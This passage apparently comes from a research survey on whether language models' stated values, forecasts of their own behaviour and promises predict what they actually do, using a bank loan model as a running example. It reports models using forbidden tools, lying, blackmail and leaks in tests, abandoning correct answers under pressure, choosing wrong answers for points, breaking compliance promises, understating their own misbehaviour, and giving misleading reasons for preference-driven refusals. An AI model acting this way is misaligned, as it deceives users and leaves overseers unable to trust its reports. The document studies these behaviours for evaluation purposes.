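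A ranking applies only when two values favour different actions, and it selects the one favoured by the higher value. It leaves much more open than a threshold does. For example, it doesn't settle whether staying silent about other lenders is dishonest when the applicant never asks about them. A ranking also doesn't set how much more one value counts than another. Read strictly, a ranking with honesty first means that the smallest gain in honesty outweighs any harm to the bank. But most people who rank honesty first mean only that it usually takes priority, so a single choice in favour of loyalty doesn't break their rule.

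A researcher can make a ranking of values more precise by asking for a frequency. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses one prompt that has the model estimate in how many of 100 situations it would prioritise one value over another. If the model answers 90, researchers can compare that figure with its later choices. A ranking such as "honesty before loyalty" is harder to contradict because it fits any figure from 51 to 100.

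### General principles and concrete scenarios

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment) and a few other topics. The possible answers to each question stood for competing principles. Each model answered 11 wordings of every question, and the researchers counted the principle it chose in more than half of them as its stated principle.

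The models then faced 124 concrete scenarios, five or six per general question on average. The researchers varied one factor at a time, such as the number of people harmed, the model's role, or what other people had chosen. For example, GPT-4.1 said it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve a self-driving car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. The researchers counted the last choice as a deviation from the stated principle.

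That is a harsh reading, because the general question was about trading one life for five. GPT-4.1 broke a broader principle (save as many people as possible) that the researchers had inferred from its answer. Some other scenarios are fairer tests. One pair describes the same outcome in two ways, as a treatment that saves 100 of 300 patients or one that lets 200 of them die, so the facts give a model no reason to change its choice. In another pair, GPT-4.1 preferred the more attractive partner when playing a man and the richer one when playing a woman. It explained the woman's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, although the scenarios differed only in the sexes of the people.

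The table gives the average of D, the gap between a model's general answers and its choices in the scenarios.

| Kind of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The two models shifted by about the same amount overall, but on different topics. Some of the deviation is noise, because each question had few scenarios. A model that gave independent answers and favoured a principle 80% of the time in both settings would still have an average D of roughly 0.17.

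Gu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 changed its principles more deeply than Gemini, because it scored higher on a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the share of general answers that favour a principle and q is the share of scenario choices that fit it, the divergence is

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 on this measure and Gemini 0.42. But the formula uses the same two proportions as D, so it gives no more insight into a model's reasoning than D does. It is also very sensitive to unanimous answers. If a model's scenario choices split evenly and it endorsed the principle in 10 of the 11 wordings, the divergence is 0.24. If it endorsed the principle in all 11, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers add 0.001 to the denominator, and the divergence jumps to 1.20. Two of the 23 questions produce most of the difference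 between the models. Without them, GPT-4.1 averages 0.50 and Gemini 0.44.

The study initially included Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well, but the model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though they required a choice. It did take sides in the concrete scenarios, but the researchers left it out of the comparison because they could not identify its stated principles.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such scenarios are hypothetical and so don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense. GPT-4.1 had no reason to believe it was driving a car. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A model that ranked honesty first and then avoided such questions would be a good example of a mismatch, but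 the experiments measured only choices and did not collect stated rankings to compare them with.

### Comparing two rankings

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared whole rankings of values. They took 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get each model's stated ranking, they asked it 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more or should take precedence.

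The researchers inferred a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings, which were devised to rank chess players.

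Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. For n values without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose Models X and Y state the same ranking of four values but choose differently.

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in Model X's choices | Rank in Model Y's choices |
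|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loyalty | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 6 | 2 |
| ρ | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Only Model Y puts loyalty before honesty, although it has the higher correlation. A correlation summarises the whole ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model follows a particular rule in it. It also doesn't measure how often the model chooses each value. If a model chooses honesty over loyalty in 55 of 100 conflicts, the ranks can match perfectly even though 45 choices go against the stated order.

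The correlation between the models' stated rankings and the rankings observed in their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, unrelated rankings often produce correlations this far from zero, so the results suggest no relationship rather than a reversal. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

The stated rankings were unstable, which may be part of the explanation. Agreement between rankings across the five wordings of the question was 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Claude, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between choices across five settings was higher, at 0.69 and 0.76.

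The observed rankings have a weakness too, because they depend on which dilemmas the researchers used. The dilemmas centre on risky behaviour such as deception, power seeking and violations of privacy. If privacy usually supported the cautious action, a model that only avoided risk would appear to value privacy. Human raters checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions, but this doesn't show that those values drove the choice. The choice of measure also affected the results in a study of people, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. People's stated priorities matched their ratings of AI responses only when the researchers measured each attribute by other participants' impressions instead of features of the text.

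### The effect of neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison with 24 models and varied the answers they could give. In the forced version, a model had to choose one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The researchers excluded these neutral answers when calculating the rankings.

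| Neutral answers allowed when stating values? | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas? | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varied widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Yes | No | Clearly higher across models (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

The increase from 0.2 to 0.7 makes sense if many forced answers are arbitrary. A model might firmly prefer honesty to creativity but have no general view on honesty and privacy. If it must choose between the latter two, its arbitrary pick counts as much in the ranking as its firm preference. When neutral answers were available, the models used them in 48% to 100% of comparisons, and the ranking from the remaining answers better matched their choices.

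The wording may also have contributed to the improvement. The expanded questions ask which value should generally take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma than some of the original questions, such as which value is more important. If the forced version kept the original wording, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the neutral options.

Leaving out neutral answers also leaves less evidence. A model that is neutral on 95% of 1,200 comparisons gives only 60 usable answers for ranking 16 values. The same problem explains much of the collapse in correlation when neutral answers were available in the dilemmas. Some versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal about 70% of the time. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was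 neutral 98% of the time would have made only 60 choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A near-zero correlation for such a model doesn't mean it acted against its values, because it rarely chose between them.

The right version of the test depends on how people will use the model. If the loan model must always approve or refuse, forced choices are the relevant behaviour, though it still makes sense to let the model report that it has no firm ranking. If it can refer a case to an officer, answering "it depends" is also a decision. The bank would then care more about how often the model refers cases than about the correlation between its stated values and its choices in the few cases it decides.

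Among the 16 models with published capability scores, more capable models had better-matching rankings when only the stated comparisons allowed neutral answers (rank correlation 0.58). This result is tentative because an ordinary correlation on the same data was not statistically significant, and the pattern did not appear in the other two versions of the test.

The values a model seems to hold can change with the length of its answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) inferred value preferences from short and long answers by five small models and found that the two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated.

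### Showing a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They required the model to identify the values behind each action, compare the highest-ranked value on each side, and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

This prompting did not reliably bring choices closer to the stated ranking. The correlation rose modestly for a few models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but fell for many others, including every Claude model tested. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which similar prompts improved the match by about 23% with three values but 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long for the prompts to help.

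The scoring may also understate how well models obeyed. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first, privacy second and creativity last. If truthfulness and creativity support one action and privacy supports the other, an obedient model chooses the first action, and the scoring counts this as a win for creativity over privacy, even though creativity ranks lower. Over thousands of dilemmas, such wins could keep even a perfectly obedient model's correlation well below 1. The paper reports only the correlations, not the share of choices that followed the procedure, so it is unclear whether the Claude models ignored their rankings or applied them and still scored badly.

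### From preferences to advice, refusals and effort

The experiments so far tested models' preferences about abstract values. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked about specific donation recipients. Five unnamed frontier models from two companies compared 72 recipients in pairs, choosing the one in each pair with the more positive impact on the world. Each model also ranked 36 of them directly, and this ranking correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the one from its pairwise choices.

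The researchers then tested whether these preferences predicted behaviour in separate conversations.

| Later behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a user's $100,000 between 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise, more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions when the prize goes to the recipient | −0.24 to 0.64 |

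Of all these value experiments, statements and choices match most closely in the one on donation advice, but its two questions are nearly the same. A model that has judged which recipient does more good has little left to decide when a user asks where to donate. The result shows that the model's judgment stays the same across conversations and wordings, which was not true of the abstract values, but it doesn't show that the judgment would affect a different kind of behaviour.

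The refusals are more surprising, because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently. All five were more likely to refuse to give advice when the recipients were ones they favored less. The reasons they gave often did not reflect this. One model attributed about nine in ten of its refusals to the need to stay neutral, whether or not it favored the recipients. A neutral policy would produce equal refusal rates for all recipients, yet this model's refusals correlated with its preferences at 0.76. Three other models mostly explained that donating is a personal decision, which is equally true for every recipient. A user could not detect the pattern from a single refusal.

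Task performance was much harder to predict from the models' preferences. In the reading test, the user promised to donate a cash prize to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. Even where the correlation was strongest, at 0.64, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%.

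The researchers found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking exercises. They compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and they acknowledge that the test could have missed small effects. It would not have detected a difference as small as the one in the reading test.

Other studies differ on whether models' preferences affect their effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' preferences and their performance when success at generating text was linked to an outcome they ranked higher. Both findings could be correct, because persistence and success are different measures.

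A weak effect on performance does not mean that a model failed to follow a stated rule, because a model that considers one charity better than another has not said it will work harder for it. Most users would hope that it does not. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress such effects. The preferences do have clear implications for donation advice, and the models' advice was consistent with them.

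### What a ranking commits a model to

A model could report its ranking of values correctly and still choose against that ranking in a detailed case. People who value honesty over tact still praise a friend's bad cooking without having misdescribed their values. Similarly, a dilemma about faked results and dying patients involves many considerations that the words "truthfulness" and "care" leave out.

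Research on people supports part of this objection. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that even in humans, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, while an intention to do a particular thing predicts that behaviour substantially better. Comparing a broad statement with a narrow choice may therefore produce a gap in people as well as in language models.

But if every choice is compatible with the ranking, the ranking can't be used to predict choices. The bank wants to know what the loan model will tell applicants, and a statement that fits either answer doesn't help. Special circumstances can explain why a model protected privacy in one dilemma, but they don't easily explain why a value it ranked 14th came first across 3,000 dilemmas, unless the whole set was unusual. All the flagship models that Chiu and colleagues tested placed privacy first or second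 in their choices. Someone who knew only how the other models chose would therefore have predicted where privacy ranked in GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices better than those two models' own rankings did.

Past choices can be a better guide than stated values in other settings too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' preferences directly and then had them play games in which self-interest conflicted with other people's interests or the environment. The direct measurements suggested more concern for others and the environment than the models showed in the games, but choices in one game helped predict choices in another.

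Given this objection, a single choice should not count as a broken rule, as in the case of the car and the two pedestrians. But the objection doesn't make an abstract ranking more useful to the bank. The bank would do better to describe the applicant who asks about cheaper lenders and ask the model how often, in 100 such conversations, it would give an honest answer.

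## Forecasts of their own behaviour across nine tests

A bank can ask the loan model how often it would answer honestly in 100 conversations about cheaper lenders, then check the forecast. If the model predicts 90 and is honest in 88, the forecast is accurate, but it may only describe AI assistants in general, just as a stated threshold may only be what any prudent lender would give. If the bank had instead trained the model on transcripts of pushy salespeople and it were now honest only half the time, a forecast based on AI assistants in general would still be 90, which would be wrong for this unusual model.

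Privileged access is philosophers' term for self-knowledge that outsiders can't get in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. Researchers test a model for privileged access by comparing its report with that of an outsider who has the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) did this for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. An earlier experiment had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But a reader can infer the temperature from the sentence's style, and the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than other models that had only read it.

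### Predicting a single answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found better evidence for privileged access. The researchers showed models a prompt and asked them to predict, without reasoning in writing first, a property of their own answer, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour making money. They then ran the prompt by itself to see what the models answered.

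Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

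The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts too. Where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although the training included no forecasts.

The advantage did not extend to everything a bank might ask about. Models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. After both models were trained on Llama's record, Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would be swayed, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

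*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any such training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (p = 0.021). This result covered four tasks, including predicting a given word of an answer. In one task, a model predicted what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it first reasoned at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choices were.

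However, a model can predict itself better than others do without knowing anything about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes other researchers' argument that models predict any model better the more it resembles them. A model resembles itself most, and those researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this resemblance would produce. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer to the prompt, then identifies the property in question, which fits the objection fairly well. A model could do this for one loan application it can see in full, but it is less clear how it could do so for a rule covering thousands of applications it has yet to see.

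### How to score a forecast

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, comes closer to testing a rule because its models forecast how often they do something across many situations. The study covers nine tests and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or medium models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

One test measures sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user disagrees. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this situation for each subject and ask the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

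They score the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here fᵢ is the forecast for subject i, bᵢ is the measured rate, and f̄ and b̄ are their averages. These invented forecasts show what makes a forecast score well.

| Subject | Measured rate | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40% | 12% | 30% | 0% |
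| History | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Physics | 20% | 8% | 40% | 0% |
| Biology | 10% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | 0.4 | Undefined, scored as 0 |
| Average error | | −16 points | 0 points | −25 points |

Forecast A's figures are all far too low, but it gets a perfect score because it correctly identifies where the model gives in more often. Forecast B has the right average but the wrong order. The researchers therefore report the average error separately. Llama 3.3 70B's real answers looked like Forecast C, with 0% for every subject.

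Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain noise. If the true rate is 30%, a rate measured over 20 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points. So Blandfort and Pawar estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect forecast. It is the square root of the share of variation in the measured rates that is real. If that share is 64%, the ceiling is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.4 is half the maximum. The researchers left out any pairing of model and test for which the share was below 50% or the model's rate never varied.

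The generic control asks about a capable AI agent in general instead of "you" and otherwise gives the model the same information. A forecast containing information about the particular model should beat this control. For the one subject given as an example, Llama answered 0% to both questions.

In a more generous version, the model sees the exact test items, including the user's objection, and makes a forecast for each. The average of these is its forecast for the subject. Llama's correlation then reached 0.20, but averaging the other models' measured rates gave 0.37.

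### Forecasts about itself and about AI in general

| Behaviour tested | About itself, from a description | About itself, with the exact items | About AI agents in general, with the exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some groups in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
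| Abandoning a correct answer | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Mean over all models and tests | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

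The models' forecasts of their own behaviour were almost useless when they had only a description to go on. Seeing the exact items helped, but the forecasts still achieved only about a quarter of what the noise ceilings allowed. Asking the models about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking about themselves (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any benefit from the self-directed question is probably small.

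Inconsistent answers can't explain the weak self-reports, because the models gave nearly the same forecasts when asked again. The descriptions may instead have suggested different situations from those in the tests. To check this, the researchers generated new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured the models' behaviour in them. In most of the tests they checked, the self-reports matched that behaviour no better.

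The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecasts did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison favours the other models, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's forecasts at a time, the forecasts correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

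Models showed no special insight into their own behaviour when given their own records, either. When they saw their measured rates in some situations and forecast the rest, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reached 0.28 with the same records. In a separate check, models predicted equally well from their own records and from other models' records. A bank that wants to forecast its loan model's decisions could therefore give the past decisions to a different model and expect equally accurate forecasts.

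### When a null result means something

Finding no self-knowledge is informative only if a model has something distinctive to know about itself. On the knowledge questions, the models mostly struggled with the same subjects. A model could describe AI in general and be almost right about itself, so failing to beat the generic control is very weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of each behaviour is specific to a model:

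specific share = 1 − (r_others / c)²

Here r_others is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_others is 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.95, the share is about 0.10, and a self-report can add little. If r_others is 0.30 with the same ceiling, the share is about 0.90. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, since a model may differ from the others in ways it could never report. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

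The estimated shares were about 0.04 for knowledge questions and 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. They were 0.62 for using a forbidden tool, 0.69 for passing customers to a human, 0.76 for favouring groups and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

Self-knowledge should help most in the airline tests, where models' forecasts about themselves beat the generic control. But the averaged forecasts that other models made about themselves did about as well, with correlations of 0.24 for breaking policy and 0.21 for passing customers on. The wording of the question may have helped more than any knowledge of the particular model. Each correlation rests on only seven tasks, and the models saw only the start of what could become a long conversation.

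The test of group bias, which includes loan decisions, gives a more convincing null result because it has 33 measured conditions per model and shows the model everything that defines the case. Models' forecasts about themselves and about AI in general both correlated with behaviour at 0.26. After controlling for the other models' behaviour, a model's forecasts about itself still had a small partial correlation of 0.15 with its own behaviour. The remaining correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or a careful reading of the test items that would help predict any model.

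### Forecasts that flatter the model

Forecasts were mostly more favourable when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, forecasts for the model itself were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description and 9 points lower when based on the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they had specified in advance.

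A lower forecast can be more accurate. When models worked from a description, their forecasts of how often they would choose a wrong answer to earn points were 2 percentage points too low, while their forecasts for AI in general were 31 percentage points too high. On most of the harmful behaviours, however, the forecasts about AI in general were closer to the measured rates.

In the forbidden-tool test, every model forecast from a description that it would never use the tool. This forecast was correct in all ten measured conditions for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and for GPT-5.5 in both settings. The researchers left these three entries out of the correlations because their rates never varied. The other nine entries used the tool about 42% of the time on average. Since the forecasts were all the same, nobody could have used them to tell which models would use the tool.

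Describing a test more fully could make the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing wrong answers fell from 75% to 0% once the prompt explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%.

The models might have deliberately misreported their rates. To test this, the researchers used a survey technique in which a model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, not which ones. The resulting estimates did not correlate with the models' behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models were simply concealing embarrassing behaviour, though the researchers concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

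A model asked what it would do may also state a policy instead of making a forecast. In one comparison of wordings, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were asked about AI in general. The models tended to answer the first kind with a policy ("I would not") and the second with an estimate of frequency. Likewise, a bank that asks its loan model for its decision rule may get a statement of what a good assistant should do.

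### Larger models and further training

The study did not detect any gain in self-report accuracy from smaller models to frontier models. The average gain was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a useful improvement. This comparison covers only four tests, partly because some frontier models misbehaved too rarely on the others to be scored. Where larger models forecast their own behaviour better, their predictions of other models improved just as much.

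Training produced much larger gains on a narrow target. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often the models had answered "yes" to questionnaire items, then tested forecasts of each model's bias towards "yes". This bias is how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". On new categories of question, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its own bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

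But the training also changed the bias. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts correlated more closely with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Another round of training on the new record could shift the behaviour again. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem, because the training works fully only if the model ends up behaving as its latest record describes. They name Llama as the clearest case, but its forecasts fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74), which suggests otherwise.

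The gains did not spread widely to the other tests. The researchers also repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, which raised Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its average self-report correlation on the behaviour tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one answer and knowing one's general tendencies therefore seem to be separate abilities.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model can compute a single answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that answer to the report. They suggest that a rate across thousands of situations, by contrast, may not be represented anywhere while the model answers. The hypothesis has to explain how Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to report planted weights, even though those weights also govern many decisions.

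### Forecasts compared with explanations

The 2026 study of explanations by Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, because observers learned slightly more from a model's own explanations than from another model's. The comparison was demanding because it used only the top three models from each family and observers from neither of the families being compared. Seeing their own written reasoning could explain the advantage for reasoning models, but not for the Gemma 3 models, which were the only ones without such reasoning and had the smallest advantage of the five families.

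The tasks differ in ways that could account for the disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar's models forecast how often they would do something, sometimes from only a short description. Mayne and colleagues' models were given one case and explained their decision about it. The order of answer and explanation was random, so some explanations came first and may have influenced the answer. Explaining one case could also be easier than forecasting because the model has just worked through the relevant facts.

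The two studies' results are also closer to each other than their conclusions suggest. The explanation study found a small self-advantage, and the forecasting study can't rule one out. The main disagreement is over whether such a small advantage would count as self-knowledge.

Suppose model A treats chest pain as the best sign of heart disease and model B treats age as the best sign. Both predict heart disease for an older patient with chest pain. A's explanation, which cites the pain, helps an observer predict A's answer for a younger patient with the same pain. B's explanation, which cites age, misleads the observer. But A needs no self-knowledge to write a helpful explanation, because the same opinion about heart disease produces both the explanation and its next answer.

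Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of this effect in preliminary data. When they asked models to forecast how another named model would do on knowledge questions, the forecasts fitted the forecaster's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The way a model read the questions apparently affected its forecasts, whichever model they were about. In the final data, the self-advantage on this test almost disappeared.

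### An experiment to separate the two

A researcher could settle more of this by collecting forecasts and explanations from the same model about the same kind of decision. The loan model would first forecast how often it refuses various kinds of applicant. Then, in fresh conversations, it would decide individual applications and explain each decision. Outside observers would use either the forecasts or the explanations to predict its decisions on the same set of altered applications, so both kinds of statement could be scored on the same measure.

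The comparison needs an outsider that closely resembles the model. The researcher could train a copy of the loan model to give unusual weight to one factor, such as the length of an applicant's employment, and use the original as the outsider. The original would receive the copy's training examples in its prompt, and would see the copy's decision whenever it had to explain one. The two models would share most of their knowledge and habits of expression, so resemblance would give the copy much less of an advantage.

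The copy would also forecast and explain the decisions of a different lending model without its unusual preference. If it cites length of employment for that model too, it is probably expressing its new opinion about lending. If it cites length of employment only for its own decisions, and this helps observers predict them, that is better evidence of self-knowledge. Training might still have taught the copy a fact about itself, so the researcher should repeat the experiment using a steering vector instead of training.

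If the copy beat the original only when explaining decisions, both studies could be right, and models would have some access to a decision they had just made but not to their general tendencies. The bank could then learn something from the model's explanation of a particular refusal, but should not expect the same from a rule the model stated in advance. If the copy's forecasts also beat the original's, the nine tests would have missed a real ability. If the copy did no better when describing itself than when describing the other lender, resemblance would be enough to explain the advantage Mayne and colleagues found.

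## Promises by agents and answers to safety questionnaires

People are most likely to rely on a model's stated rule when they are about to give the model tools. Before a bank lets its loan model open customer files and send decisions, someone will probably ask what it would do if a manager pressed it to skip a check. If the model says it would follow the policy, that answer is a promise, which expresses an intention, but the bank will treat it as a forecast when deciding how much access to allow.

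### A promise that every run makes

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, compared promises of this kind with later choices. They wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps the agent's instructions and memory. They ran the agent on three open models in turn.

In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Next they described a situation in a regulated industry and gave the agent several options. Finally, they challenged its choice and let it choose again. Some situations included a deadline, an insistent manager or an argument that the rule was illegitimate. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the strength of each promise from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

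| Model | Average strength of promise | Runs that broke the promise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% | 3.9% to 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% | 3.1% to 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 2.9% | 1.1% to 5.0% |

Every promise scored at least 4, the score for a strong commitment. Since the agents promised to comply in every run, the share of runs in which they broke their promise is the same as the share in which they broke the rules.

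The agents kept their promises in at least 93.8% of runs, but the conditions were easy because the promise was still in the conversation when the agent made its choice, and the agent picked from a list instead of using tools. The exact rates are also uncertain. Each model's 480 runs repeated 96 test items five times, and those items came from only 12 scenarios, so GLM's roughly 29 failures could come from a handful of items. The rates also exclude runs in which the judge could not tell what the agent had chosen. Most of these were GLM's, and if all of GLM's excluded runs were violations, its violation rate would be about 9% or 10%.

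### Why the promise doesn't help

A bank that hears GLM's promise might feel reassured, and the promise will usually turn out to be true. But it tells the bank nothing about which runs will go wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(break | promise) = P(promise | break) × P(break) / P(promise)

Every run includes a promise, whether or not the agent later breaks it, so P(promise | break) and P(promise) both equal 1. The chance of a violation therefore stays at 6.2% after the bank hears the promise.

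A promise is useful for supervision only if agents that are going to break the rules word it differently from the rest. Suppose the bank plans 1,000 runs, can supervise only 100 of them, and about 62 agents will break the rules. If every agent makes the same promise, the bank has to choose the 100 at random and will catch about six of the 62. Now suppose that 100 of the agents hedge their promises, and that 40 of those later break the rules. The bank could supervise those 100 and catch 40 of the 62.

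If an agent always makes the same promise, its promises also can't be used to detect a change in its behaviour. In most of the runs, the agent's instructions described it as an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and its memory recorded three times it had resisted pressure. Without this material, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% of runs to 91.2%, so it broke the rules about three times as often. It promised strong compliance in every run, with and without the material.

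The promises may contain a little more information than the researchers used. Since every score was 4 or 5, GLM's average of 4.90 means that about a tenth of its promises scored 4. The three models also rank in the same order by average score as by compliance rate, although this would happen by chance one time in six. Kang and colleagues counted every score of 4 or above as a commitment and did not report whether the weaker promises were broken more often. They suggest that a more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for the scenario, might produce answers that vary more.

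### Instructions about how to do the work

Shin gave agents real tools and recorded every call they made. The example of the auditor's fifty files comes from these experiments, in which an agent could read files one at a time or process them together. The procedure was the user's rule, not the model's, but an agent that agrees to it has still said what it will do. Shin defines the compliance gap as

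CG = VCR − ACR

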